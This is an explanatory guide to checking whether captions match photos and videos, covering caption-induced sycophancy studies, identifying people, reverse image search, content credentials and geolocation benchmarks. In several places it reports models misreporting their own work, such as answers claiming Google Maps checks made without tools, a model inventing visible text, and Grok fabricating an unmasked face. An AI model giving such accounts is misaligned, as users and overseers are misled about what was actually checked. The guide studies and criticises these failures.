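A model that reads the caption first may report what the caption says instead of what the picture shows. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, call this "multimodal contextual sycophancy". Their September study used 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photos. For each odd picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer, and a true, a false and an irrelevant sentence to go with it. The cases with ordinary photos had the same structure. In one case, the coffee in the picture had salt in it, the false sentence said sugar, and GPT-5.1 answered "sugar".

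Lai and Huang then separated looking from reading:

1. The model receives the image and the question but not the accompanying sentence. It writes a description and gives its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. In a second call, the model receives the question, the description and the sentence, and decides on an answer. Its instructions are to trust the description if the two conflict and the confidence is above 0.7. It may fall back on the sentence if the confidence is below 0.4 or the description reports that the evidence isn't visible.

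On the odd pictures with false sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received everything at once and 84.2% with the two steps. Using the description alone as the answer scored 49.7%, so the second step matters as well. A further test kept both steps but showed the sentence to the model while it wrote the description:

| Model | Everything at once | Two steps, sentence visible throughout | Two steps, sentence withheld at first |
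|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Most of GPT-5.1's improvement came from working in two steps, and withholding the sentence added the last 20.5 points. That figure may be slightly too high, because the prompt in the middle column also encouraged the model to use the sentence to identify objects. Withholding the sentence added between 3.5 and 8.2 points for four of the other models and lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by about 5. Qwen3-Instruct did best when given everything at once.

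These are adversarial cases, and the wording of the questions made them harder. Many asked what is "usually" or "typically" true, such as which food people usually heat in a microwave, but the scoring accepted only what was in the odd picture (ice cream). GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with no sentence, and adding a true sentence lowered its score to 17.8%. The instructions for the second step were to answer about the particular image, so part of the gain probably came from making the question clearer.

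The effect also depended heavily on the source of the false sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with everything at once and 85.0% with the two steps, a gain of 17 points instead of 76. The other three models in this smaller test did better with everything at once. But the original false sentences also cut GPT-5.1's score on the ordinary photos from 64.0% to 39.1%, so the problem isn't confined to odd pictures.

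In Lai and Huang's cases the picture contains the answer, but a real flood photo may fit captions naming twenty different cities equally well. The experiment therefore supports describing the footage first, but not trusting the footage over the text on every question. Lai and Huang also warn against always preferring the image, and they tested no video or audio.

Text can also make a model abandon a correct answer about an image. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) tested eleven models on 920 multiple-choice questions about images that all of them had already answered correctly. The researchers sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer through repetition, false reasoning, claimed expertise or emotional language. After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 84.6%, and GPT-4o-mini fell to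 16.3%. Adding an instruction to examine the image carefully improved the four commercial models' accuracy by only 4 to 9 points, which suggests that such an instruction is a weak safeguard. The figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary captions mislead current assistants, because the messages were more forceful than most captions and the models ran without extended reasoning.

Newer models seem to read unusual pictures much better. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the same collection of unusual pictures in November. The models answered according to the picture rather than the usual expectation in 90% to 95% of cases, excluding replies that fitted neither. Heavy blurring lowered this to between 76% and 91%, which is relevant to footage that has lost quality through repeated sharing. This test included no false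 captions, but Oamen and colleagues added false claims to the captions of their charts, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the charts about as well as they had without them. The danger is probably smaller than GPT-5.1's 7.9% suggests, though none of these studies measured it on news footage.

In a chat, the photo and caption usually arrive together, so withholding the caption requires the developer to make a separate call with the image alone. Where that isn't possible, the assistant can list the visual evidence, then list the text's claims, and state whether they conflict before answering. With GPT-5.1, this single-call version scored 73.5% on Lai and Huang's main test. The version that works best depends on the model, so a developer should try both on a small set of real captions.

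After writing the description, the assistant can use the caption to decide what else to look for, such as the ministry's nameplate. It should mark anything it adds on this second look. It should also ask about rival explanations. For the Lisbon clip, it should ask both "is this tear gas?" and "could this be a flare?" In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which four small open models had kept a wrong answer suggested by the text. The models still scored 74% to 89% on questions where the right answer was yes, such as "are the women playing soccer?" for a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. They scored only 16% to 30% on questions where the right answer was no, such as "are the women playing volleyball?"

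### Identifying people

When a caption names someone, the assistant should look for a reliable source that names the person in the footage, and should not try to recognize the face. The best evidence is usually a credited caption from the photographer or news agency on the same image. A legible name tag, a nameplate on a desk or a shirt number that matches a team list can also help. A broadcaster's on-screen title is useful if the clip comes from the broadcaster, but anyone can add a title to a copy. A published schedule may show that a minister was due at an event, but not that the person in the frame is the minister.

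One reason is accuracy, because a model can misidentify even a world-famous face. Chatbots in the Tow Center's test took Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors. The risk of error is greater when the face is hidden. In January 2026 an agent of the US immigration agency ICE fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. NPR (2026) reports that X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. Grok apparently produced a face. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", so the result can look sharp and still be useless for identification. PolitiFact called the images fictional. According to Gizmodo, people then appeared to run the invented faces through facial recognition, and a name that spread online belonged to a gun-shop owner who was not an ICE agent. An assistant should never reconstruct or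 "enhance" a face to identify someone.

The other reason is privacy, which applies even when the identification is correct. A protester, a patient or a bystander may never have agreed to appear in the footage, and a name can lead strangers to their home or employer. Several companies restrict such identification. Anthropic's guide states that Claude refuses to name people in images, and Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* describes the same refusal for its Nova models, including for video. These rules also keep blind users from identifying people as sighted people do. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* acknowledged this in 2023 and said OpenAI hoped to make it possible one day, once it had found a way to address privacy and bias. Some other models do name well-known people from their faces, but users can't check a face match as they can check a credited caption.

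When an assistant names someone, it should show where the name comes from. It can write "The agency's caption identifies her as the health minister" instead of "This is the health minister", so that the user can verify the claim. If no reliable source names the person, the assistant can describe a woman in a dark suit at a lectern and say that it couldn't confirm who she is. It should not infer nationality, religion or ethnicity from appearance, even if the caption's claim depends on it. For private people, it can often correct the caption without repeating a name, for example by explaining that the agency's caption describes the man as a bystander, not the attacker.

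## Finding earlier copies and the original source

Once the assistant has described the footage, it can look for other copies. The hard part is confirming that a search result shows the same footage and has the right date.

### How an image search finds a match

A reverse image search engine converts the image into numbers and looks for stored images with similar numbers. Companies don't publish exactly how their engines do this, but three well-known techniques give a good idea of what such a search can find.

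The simplest way to match copies of a picture is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of where the picture is light and dark. One common version shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high. It compares each square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left square is brighter, otherwise 0. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits. A smaller, more compressed copy of the same photo may differ in only two or three digits, while an unrelated photo differs in about 32. But mirrored or tightly cropped copies usually don't match, because mirroring reverses the grid and a tight crop changes most of the squares.

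A second technique compares small, high-contrast details, such as the corner of a window or part of a letter. If another image has many of the same details in the same arrangement, it is probably a copy. This works better on cropped pictures, because the remaining details can still match.

The third technique uses an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces for the whole image. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can match a photo of a flooded underpass to one taken from another angle, but they also match it to photos of other flooded underpasses. To build *XFACTA*, a test set of 2,400 posts from X, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) compared image features of this kind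 to choose real posts whose pictures looked like those in the false posts, so that a program couldn't separate the two groups by appearance.

Searching with a written description of a picture tends to find lookalikes, as when o4-mini-high placed a Moroccan kitchen in Ukraine. Adding detail to the description helps little, because the page with the original probably doesn't mention the crack in a wall or the angle of a stranded van. This kind of search works best when the picture contains something that other people would also mention, such as the name of a shop.

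### Which assistants can search with an image

Qwen's *Image search*, a developer guide for Alibaba's models, lists one tool that finds images from a text description and another that finds "visually similar images" from an input image. Assistants may call either one "image search". In the guide's example of the second tool, the user asks for landscapes in a similar style, and the results are a holiday notice and a stock illustration of a stone bridge, so a result from this tool isn't necessarily a copy of the input image. The example gives a title and an address for each result but no date, so the assistant would have to find the date itself.

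It is less clear how ChatGPT searches with an image. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT Search Quality* reproduces a 2025 release note that lists searching the web with an uploaded image as a new feature, but the note doesn't say whether ChatGPT matches the image itself or searches with a description of it. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a more recent help page, says that ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into "targeted queries" for search providers, and doesn't mention uploaded images.

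Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* describes how Claude finds pictures in web results from Bing and displays them in the chat. It mentions "visual matches" as a way to identify plants, but doesn't describe searching with an image the user provides. The page lists models only up to Opus 4.7, so newer models may differ.

Google has the strongest documented connection between an assistant and an image search engine. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, combines Google Lens and Image search with Gemini, according to *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*. The separate Gemini app may not work the same way, because its help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, tells users to run a reverse image search in a tool such as Google Images.

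A developer can find out whether a particular assistant can search by image by checking whether its search tool receives an image or text. An assistant that has only text search should tell the user that it searched for a description of the image. It can also explain how to search with the image itself. In Chrome, Google tells users to right-click the image and choose "Search with Google Lens".

### Why a search on the caption can mislead

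Xiao and colleagues measured how much the starting point of a search matters, using 240 of their posts. Half were real posts from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and half were false posts that journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged. GPT-4o judged each post without evidence, then with the results of one kind of search at a time, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Evidence given to GPT-4o | Miscaptioned posts it called false | Average confidence on miscaptioned posts | Real posts it called real |
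|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 77.0 | 50.8% |
| Text found by searching the caption | 77.1% | 84.0 | 97.5% |
| Images found by searching the caption | 85.4% | 81.0 | 75.8% |
| Text found by searching with the image | 83.3% | 85.2 | 70.0% |
| Text found with search queries the model wrote | 60.4% | 88.7 | 80.0% |

Searching for the caption's text led GPT-4o to reverse some correct judgments about miscaptioned posts. The invented Manila clip shows how this can happen. If Houston really flooded, a search for "Houston flood this morning" returns accurate reports that support the caption's claim but contain nothing about the clip. The model then treats them as support for the whole post. Xiao and colleagues give the same explanation for the drop.

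Searching with the image did somewhat better, at 83.3%. The percentages fit a group of 48 miscaptioned posts, so the difference would be only three posts. The model also caught more miscaptioned posts when it had no evidence, but only because it tended to call any post false, including almost half of the real ones.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless prefer the image search for miscaptioned media. One reason is that, when they read through the results, they found it returned pages with the image itself, while searching for images using the caption often returned loosely related pictures. They also cite the model's higher confidence, but this is a weaker reason because the queries GPT-4o wrote for itself, mostly paraphrases of the caption, produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy.

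The two searches work best together. A caption search can confirm that Houston flooded, while an image search can show that the clip comes from somewhere else. When Xiao and colleagues combined them, filtered out untrustworthy sites and had GPT-4o reason in several steps, it correctly judged 91.7% of the real posts and 90.8% of the false ones. On the remaining 2,160 posts, it was right about 89% of the time. Accuracy may be lower for posts by ordinary witnesses, because a caption search can often find other outlets covering the same stories as CNN and the BBC.

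### Running the search

An assistant with the right tools can search in this order:

1. **Choose frames.** For a video, it should take at least one frame from every shot. A sharp frame with a sign or an unusual building is better than one full of smoke or water. BOOM, a fact-checking site, recommends a toolbar that splits a video into keyframes, or taking screenshots by hand if the tool is slow.
2. **Search the whole frame, then crops.** Borders, playback buttons and overlaid text can match other posts with the same layout, so the assistant should cut them off where possible. It can then crop tightly around one distinctive object.
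3. **Try a mirrored copy.** People sometimes flip a video before reposting it, which can defeat the matching. Reversed lettering is an obvious sign of this, but many scenes contain no text.
4. **Use another engine.** Each engine covers a different part of the web. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, notes that TinEye can sort its results by date, a feature that journalists asked Google to add for more than a decade.
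5. **Open each promising result.** The assistant should find the image on the page, read the text next to it, and note who published it and when.
6. **Compare the two pictures side by side.** A result counts as a copy only after this comparison.
7. **Follow the credits** from each confirmed copy to an older one.

Google's image search also lets the user add words. The assistant should first search without any, because words from the caption, such as "Houston flood", would make the results depend on the claim being checked.

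In the fifth step, the model should read selectively, because a page that contains the right image often contains a lot of unrelated text. With evidence from the image search, GPT-4o's accuracy across all 240 posts rose from 77.9% to 81.3% when a model first extracted the relevant passages. Removing untrustworthy sites instead raised it to 79.6%. Xiao and colleagues warn that extraction is expensive because it uses far more tokens.

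The comparison in the sixth step should start with things that don't move, such as windows, cracks, kerbs and lettering, to check whether the two pictures show the same place. It should then turn to people, vehicles, shadows and splashes to check whether the pictures show the same moment.

| What matches | What the result probably is |
|---|---|
| Fixed details, people, vehicles and shadows, all from the same angle | A copy of the same recording |
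| Fixed details, people and vehicles, but from another angle | Another recording of the same moment |
| Only the buildings and the street | The same place at another time |
| Only the type of scene | A lookalike |

With video, the assistant should compare the same instant in both clips, because a few seconds can change where everyone is standing.

AI systems can now do this kind of comparison well in at least some cases. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) ran an AI fact-checking agent overnight on 82 photos from X. One appeared to show the actor John Cena in public in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a photo published by the news site PerthNow in February 2023, which showed Cena on a film set in a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. In both pictures, Cena held the same paper and looked in the same direction, and a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern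 on a wall also lined up. The agent concluded that someone had added the dress to the 2023 photo. This picture was altered rather than miscaptioned, but the same comparison would confirm an unaltered copy. Caulfield was very impressed by the 82 checks, but gives no error count and notes that they still need human validation.

### Following the credits to the source

A confirmed copy is often several steps away from the person who made the recording. Suppose the Manila clip appears in a 2025 compilation of flood videos. The compilation credits an account that posted a longer version in July 2024. The account also posted two more videos from the same street that afternoon, and replied to a local reporter who asked for permission to use the first video. Each fact makes it more likely that the account's owner recorded the clip, though only the owner or another witness could confirm it.

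Credits vary in quality. "Via Facebook" names only a platform. A logo in the corner may belong to a page that collects other people's videos. News agencies also distribute pictures they received from governments, companies or members of the public, so an agency's name alone doesn't identify the photographer. The best credit is usually on the agency's own page and gives the photographer's name, the place and the date.

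A longer, sharper version with fewer logos is usually closer to the original. Sharpness is the weakest of these signs, because anyone can run a poor copy through an AI upscaler. If the assistant can't trace the copies back to the person who made the recording, it should describe the oldest version it found as the earliest known copy rather than the original.

### What an earlier copy proves

Nobody can publish footage before someone has recorded it. If a copy was online before the claimed event began, the footage can't show that event:

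recording time ≤ publication time of the copy < start of the claimed event

A single confirmed copy is enough for this argument. The person who posted it doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the pictures match and the date is real. If the Manila clip was online in July 2024, it can't show a flood in Houston in June 2026.

The older copy shows that "this morning" is false, but the clip could still show an earlier flood in Houston. The 2024 caption might give the location as Jakarta and also be wrong, so the assistant has to check it as carefully as the new caption before offering a replacement.

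If the dates of a copy and an event are a day or less apart, the assistant should convert both times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) before comparing them. At 8 a.m. on 10 June in Manila, it is still 7 p.m. on 9 June in Houston, so a copy labelled "9 June" may be newer than an event on 10 June.

An older copy also matters less when the post never claimed the picture was new. News organizations often illustrate stories with file photos. Xiao and colleagues found that some real posts from reputable outlets used images from unrelated events, and that GPT-4o labeled these posts false when it reasoned in several steps. They consider this strictness beneficial. But someone asking an assistant about the post would find it more useful to hear that the report is true and the photo comes from another event.

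Finding no older copy proves little. Search engines cover only part of the public web and generally don't cover private groups or messaging apps. Even a short video contains hundreds of frames, and an engine may have stored only the thumbnail. New posts can also take time to appear in the results. If the photo or video is new, no older copy exists, but GPT-5 wrongly treated a failed search as a sign that a Reuters photo from Gaza was AI-generated.

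The assistant should report how far the search went, for example "I searched three frames in two engines and found no copy from before 9 June." Positive evidence, such as a credited photographer's other pictures of the same scene from the same day, is much stronger than a search that finds nothing.

### Results that look older than they are

A picture on a web page can be newer than the page's date. A news site may replace the lead photo on an old article, and many sites fill their sidebars with current stories, so a search in 2026 can find a new flood photo on a page dated 2022. The assistant should check whether the article itself refers to the picture, and look for an early archived copy of the page that includes it. If it can't confirm when the picture appeared, it shouldn't use the page's date to refute a caption.

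The date shown in a search result may be when the search engine first visited the page, a date it extracted from the text, or the date of the latest update. The assistant should open the page and look for when the post itself was published.

Re-uploads make footage look newer than it is. An account that reposts a 2024 clip in 2026 gives it a new date, and dozens of other accounts may copy that version. Fifty posts from the same morning are then no better evidence than one, unless some show the scene from different angles.

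Some scenes repeat almost exactly. Protesters gather outside the same ministry every year, and a fixed traffic camera shows every flood on its road from the same angle. An older picture from that camera would show the same buildings and lane markings as the new one, but the cars and water level would differ. An assistant should compare those details before calling the new picture old.

A fact check can mislead an assistant if it concerns another clip. During a war, several explosion videos may circulate with similar captions, and an article that traces one of them doesn't establish where the others came from. Fact-checking articles also tend to include several pictures, such as the misleading post, the original and a street view for comparison, and an image search may have matched any of them. The assistant should find the picture that the verdict refers to and compare it with the user's.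 It should also check which caption the article examined. If fact-checkers rejected the claim that a clip from Manila showed Jakarta, that verdict doesn't apply to a post that correctly says Manila.

Old fact checks are still useful when the footage matches. Caulfield reports that many of the agent's 82 answers drew on earlier debunks, one of which could be ten years old. Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search engine for published fact checks, accepts images as well as words. According to Google's *3 new ways to check images and sources online*, the tool can also show how people have associated an image with different locations over time. That history can show that a photo has already been used for several floods, but it doesn't establish which location is right.

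### "About this image" and Backstory

Google has two tools that collect this kind of history. Google's *Learn more about an image* describes the first, "About this image", which users can open from Google's image results, Google Lens in its phone app, or Circle to Search. The tool isn't available in every region. Where the information exists, it shows when Google may first have found the image, how other sites use it, and pages where it appeared much earlier than in the other results. It can also show details about how the image was made or edited.

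Google describes the "first seen" date as the time when it may first have seen the image "or visually similar images", so the date could belong to a different photo of the same place. Even if it belongs to the right photo, Google may have found that photo long after it was first published. The assistant should treat the date as a reason to look for an older page, and should refute a caption only after opening that page and comparing the pictures.

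The second tool, Backstory, is closer to an assistant. Sud and Bregler (2025) announced it in *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory* as a Google DeepMind experiment built on Gemini. The user supplies an image and a written prompt, and Backstory checks whether the image is AI-generated, when and where it has been online before, and whether someone has digitally altered it. It answers follow-up questions and writes a report of its findings.

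The announcement of Backstory gives no accuracy figures, and at the time Google was working on the tool only with selected testers, including content creators and information specialists. The assistant should therefore treat a Backstory report as a set of leads and open the pages it draws on.

### What file metadata can show

An original photo file may still contain its EXIF data, such as the time and coordinates. If these agree with the visible scene and the photographer's account, they make that account more believable. If they disagree with the caption, the assistant has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

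Metadata fields are weak evidence on their own. A camera's clock may be wrong or set to another time zone, and free software can change any of the fields. Google warns that editing tools can alter the credit and source details that "About this image" displays, and says in another version of its help page that it doesn't validate the metadata. The dates on a downloaded video can be especially misleading, because they may record when a platform processed the file or when the user saved it.

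Content Credentials are harder to forge. They follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and work roughly like this:

1. The camera or editing program calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. (A perceptual hash, by contrast, is meant to survive small changes.)
2. It writes a record of how it made or edited the file and includes the hash.
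3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies the owner of the key.
4. Later, a checking program calculates the hash again and verifies the signature. A mismatch shows that the file or the record has changed since the signing.

A valid signature shows that a particular signer made this record for this file, but not that every statement in the record is true. A camera set to the wrong date will sign the wrong date. The signature also doesn't cover a caption someone later adds in a post. If a phone signed the Manila clip in July 2024 and a stranger posts the intact file as "Houston this morning", the signature remains valid. An assistant that replies "verified" because of it would endorse a false caption. The signed date could help refute that caption, but only if the assistant also reads the record.

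Most users won't have a file with its credentials intact. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button preserved the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Uploading a file to a platform can also remove the credentials if the platform makes a new version without copying them over.

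Missing credentials are not evidence that a file is fake. The file may never have had any, or an ordinary download may have removed them. The assistant may also be unable to read them. When The Decoder gave a video with credentials to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, the assistant confidently answered that the video had none. Google's Gemini app can display a summary of an image's credentials, including its edit history and whether AI was involved. An assistant without a tool for reading credentials should say that it can't check.

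Invisible watermarks are part of the picture, so they are meant to survive the copying that removes metadata. Google's SynthID marks images that AI tools from Google and its partners have made or edited. A positive result can still be ambiguous. When Caulfield ran a SynthID check on a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened, it detected a watermark but did not show which part of the picture AI had made or changed.

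The detector can apparently also be wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that the detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. If an assistant gets such a result for a photo that a named photographer has published elsewhere, it should compare the two versions before calling the photo fake.

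## Establishing where the footage was recorded

An assistant should test any place name, including one from an older copy, against the footage itself. This means proposing possible locations and then confirming one. Current models are much better at proposing locations than at confirming them.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, built a system that separates proposing locations from checking them. Gemini 3 Flash proposes up to three candidates and lists what is uncertain about each. The system then reads any text in the picture, searches the web and checks maps, and uses the results to support, refute or refine each candidate. In one example, a photo showed a wholesale market with lorries. The model proposed Mexico City first and Guadalajara second, because both have a market called "Central de Abasto". Only the Guadalajara market had nearby businesses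 that fit the scene, and Guadalajara was the correct location.

The full system placed 16.9% of 2,524 street photos within 500 metres of the true spot, compared with 12.7% without the checking stage. Most of the answers were still too far off to identify a street.

### Clues that narrow the search

Readable text usually narrows the search fastest. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, describes a test photo from Copenhagen in which a bus stop display showed the street name, Nørrebrogade. But a road sign may name a town 40 kilometres away, and many businesses share a name. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a photo of a "Stags Head" pub in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 located it correctly. Two other Claude models fixed on a more famous pub of that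 name in New Zealand; one answered Wellington and the other Melbourne.

Road markings, signposts, bollards and utility poles are the next things to check, because they often follow national or regional standards. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Street View images, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he starts with these. In one picture, a red-roofed house suggested Spain or Portugal to him, and what looked like eucalyptus trees suggested northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. He decided on Spain because the signposts were flat and wide, a type common there but not in Portugal.

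Clues that are ambiguous on their own can together narrow down a location. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collects 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other expert players. One explanation concerns a road with double yellow centre lines, which many countries in the Americas use. Its wooden poles had a crossbar common in the United States and Canada but also found in Argentina. Other poles were round and concrete, a style found in Argentina and some European countries. Only Argentina fitted all three clues.

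An assistant can name the wrong country if it treats a design shared by several countries as unique to one. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a road in Germany based on a white roadside post with an orange reflector, but the road was in Czechia.

Architecture, terrain and vegetation usually narrow the location only to a large area. A roof style may cover half a country, and people have planted palms and eucalyptus far outside their native ranges. Terrain is more useful once the assistant has a candidate town, because it can compare the outline of a ridge in the footage with the hills around that town. In scenes without signs, these clues may be the only ones available. The experts cited vegetation almost four times as often as language, probably because many of their pictures were of country roads.

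Some of their clues are useless for news footage. They cited features of Street View itself, such as the camera car, 308 times.

### Clues that can travel

Clothing, vehicles, flags and packaging are weak evidence because people carry them from place to place. One way to judge a clue is to ask how much more often it would appear in one candidate place than in another:

strength of a clue = P(clue | place A) / P(clue | place B)

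Suppose a Manchester United shirt appears in 3% of street scenes in Manchester and 1% in Lagos. The shirt is only three times as common in Manchester, so it is weak evidence that footage was recorded there. A fixed street sign with a Lagos street name might be thousands of times more common in Lagos than in Manchester, which would make it much stronger evidence. An assistant that ignores this difference can be misled by a single shirt, as Grok was by the words "Venice Beach".

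Several movable items together can still mislead. Di Gisi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photo of the harbour at Marzamemi in Sicily. The model placed the photo in Tyre, Lebanon, based on palm trees, warm light, a flat-roofed building with arches, the number on a jet ski and some common vans. With a different prompt, it placed the photo in Crete, partly because it misread a boat's registration number.

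Number plates are somewhat better evidence when there are many of them. Thirty parked cars with Spanish plates suggest the footage was recorded in Spain, but one such car may belong to a tourist.

### Confirming one place

To confirm a candidate, an assistant with access to maps can work in this order:

1. **List several fixed features** in the footage before looking at the map. Rooflines, bridges, junctions, lamp posts and window patterns are good choices.
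2. **Record how they are arranged.** The church may be behind the bank, for example, and to the right of the bridge.
3. **Find the same arrangement** on a map or satellite image, then compare details in street-level images.
4. **Look for a feature that would rule the place out.** This could be something in the footage that is missing from the candidate place, or something in the place that the camera should have captured but didn't.
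5. **Check the dates of the reference images.** A building may have gone up or come down since.

In an invented example, a clip of a flooded street is captioned "Harwick this afternoon". A search for similar streets also finds one in the town of Melby.

| Feature in the clip | Harwick | Melby |
|---|---|---|
| Stone bridge with three arches | Matches | Matches |
| Church with a square tower at the end of the street | Matches | Matches |
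| Bank on the corner to the left of the bridge | Matches | Matches |
| Side street between the bank and the church | No: an unbroken row of old houses | Matches |

An assistant that looked only for similarities could give three accurate reasons for believing the caption. The side street rules out Harwick if the reference images are recent enough and the clip isn't mirrored (the bank's name reads the right way round). It doesn't fully confirm Melby, because a third town might also fit, so the assistant should next compare finer details in the clip with images of Melby, such as the spacing of the bank's windows and the position of the lamp posts.

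In a similar case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to locate a real photo of a park in Milan. With one prompt, it relied on a hooded crow and the style of the lamp posts, and chose the wrong Milan park. With another, it also used the shape of the pond and the fences, and correctly chose Parco Sempione. Di Gisi and colleagues report that this second answer included checks against external resources, but the set-up they describe gives the model no map tool. Talreja and colleagues found answers that reported using Google Maps from models that had no tools, much like the made-up checks in Copilot's answer about the Myanmar photo.

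Matching the street establishes where the camera was, which may be far from the event. A video filmed from a balcony in one town can show smoke rising from the next town. The assistant can use two landmarks in the frame to work out which direction the camera faced. The smoke lies somewhere along a line in that direction, but finding its distance takes a second video filmed from another position. The smoke is where the two lines cross.

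### How well models guess places

In June 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat compared 20 models with Google Lens at locating 25 of its own holiday photos. The photos came from every continent, and some had no recognizable features. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models beat Lens by a small margin and the rest did worse.

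Two months later Bellingcat added newer tools and dropped five photos that it had published in the meantime. It scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (accurate and specific). GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first and that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. Only AI Mode recognized a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most of the older models had picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, because it also has a Ferris wheel. But that wheel stands on a pier, and the one in the photo stood behind dunes.

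Di Gisi and colleagues used private photos that had never been online, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of nine models, named the exact location for 66% of the photos and the right country for up to 95%. The scoring counted either the precise place or the city as exact. The collection has 100 photos, almost all from Europe, but nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41. If the scores cover only 41 photos, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro with the simplest prompt (66% to 63%) is one photo.

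Talreja and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared models with three human experts on 500 Street View scenes. The experts named the right country for 90% to 97% of the scenes they judged, with Casapu scoring highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at 91.2%, and GPT-5 scored 88.4%. The experts sometimes had a compass, which the models lacked.

Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in these three comparisons. For its September 2026 study, Anthropic gave more recent models 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos, without tools or metadata:

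| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic compares these figures with a median error of 151 km for top GeoGuessr players, but that number comes from a different set of images. The best model's guesses would often be accurate enough to show that a caption names the wrong country, but rarely accurate enough to identify the right street, since more than three-quarters of them were over a kilometre off.

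*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 models that could turn, zoom and move through Street View. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. The finalists had a minute per round and could place their guess on a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

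Almost 46% of the models' attempts on these rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to answer. The scoring gave every guess more points than "I do not know", but for someone checking a caption, declining would often be the better answer.

### Why a good guess does not confirm a place

A model can name the right country and give false reasons for it. Talreja and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a blurred bus stop in Ukraine but claimed to read the start of a Ukrainian town's name where there was no such text. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognize a place implicitly and then look for evidence to support it. If so, the clues a model lists aren't a record of how it reached its answer. The assistant should crop the image around each clue and check that the clue is there.

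Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, tested confirmation directly. They gave five models a street photo and the name of a place, and asked whether someone had taken the photo within 150 metres of it. They measured how well each model separated true claims from false ones with

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true claims the model accepted, *F* is the share of false claims it accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the model can't tell true from false, and Zhang and Wang treat 1 as the minimum for usable discrimination.

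When the false place was 150 to 300 metres from the real one, no model reached a score of 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best with 0.68. Judging by its published scores, it accepted roughly four in five of these false claims, compared with about one in five at 3 to 6 km. Claude Opus 5 was much stricter. It accepted only 13% of false claims across all distances, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones, so in a caption check it would wrongly debunk accurate captions.

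Most captions name a city, which is easier to check than a building. When Zhang and Wang swapped in photos from another continent, the models accepted only 5% of the claims. The models judged each place by sight, without a map or search tool, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with the five steps above.

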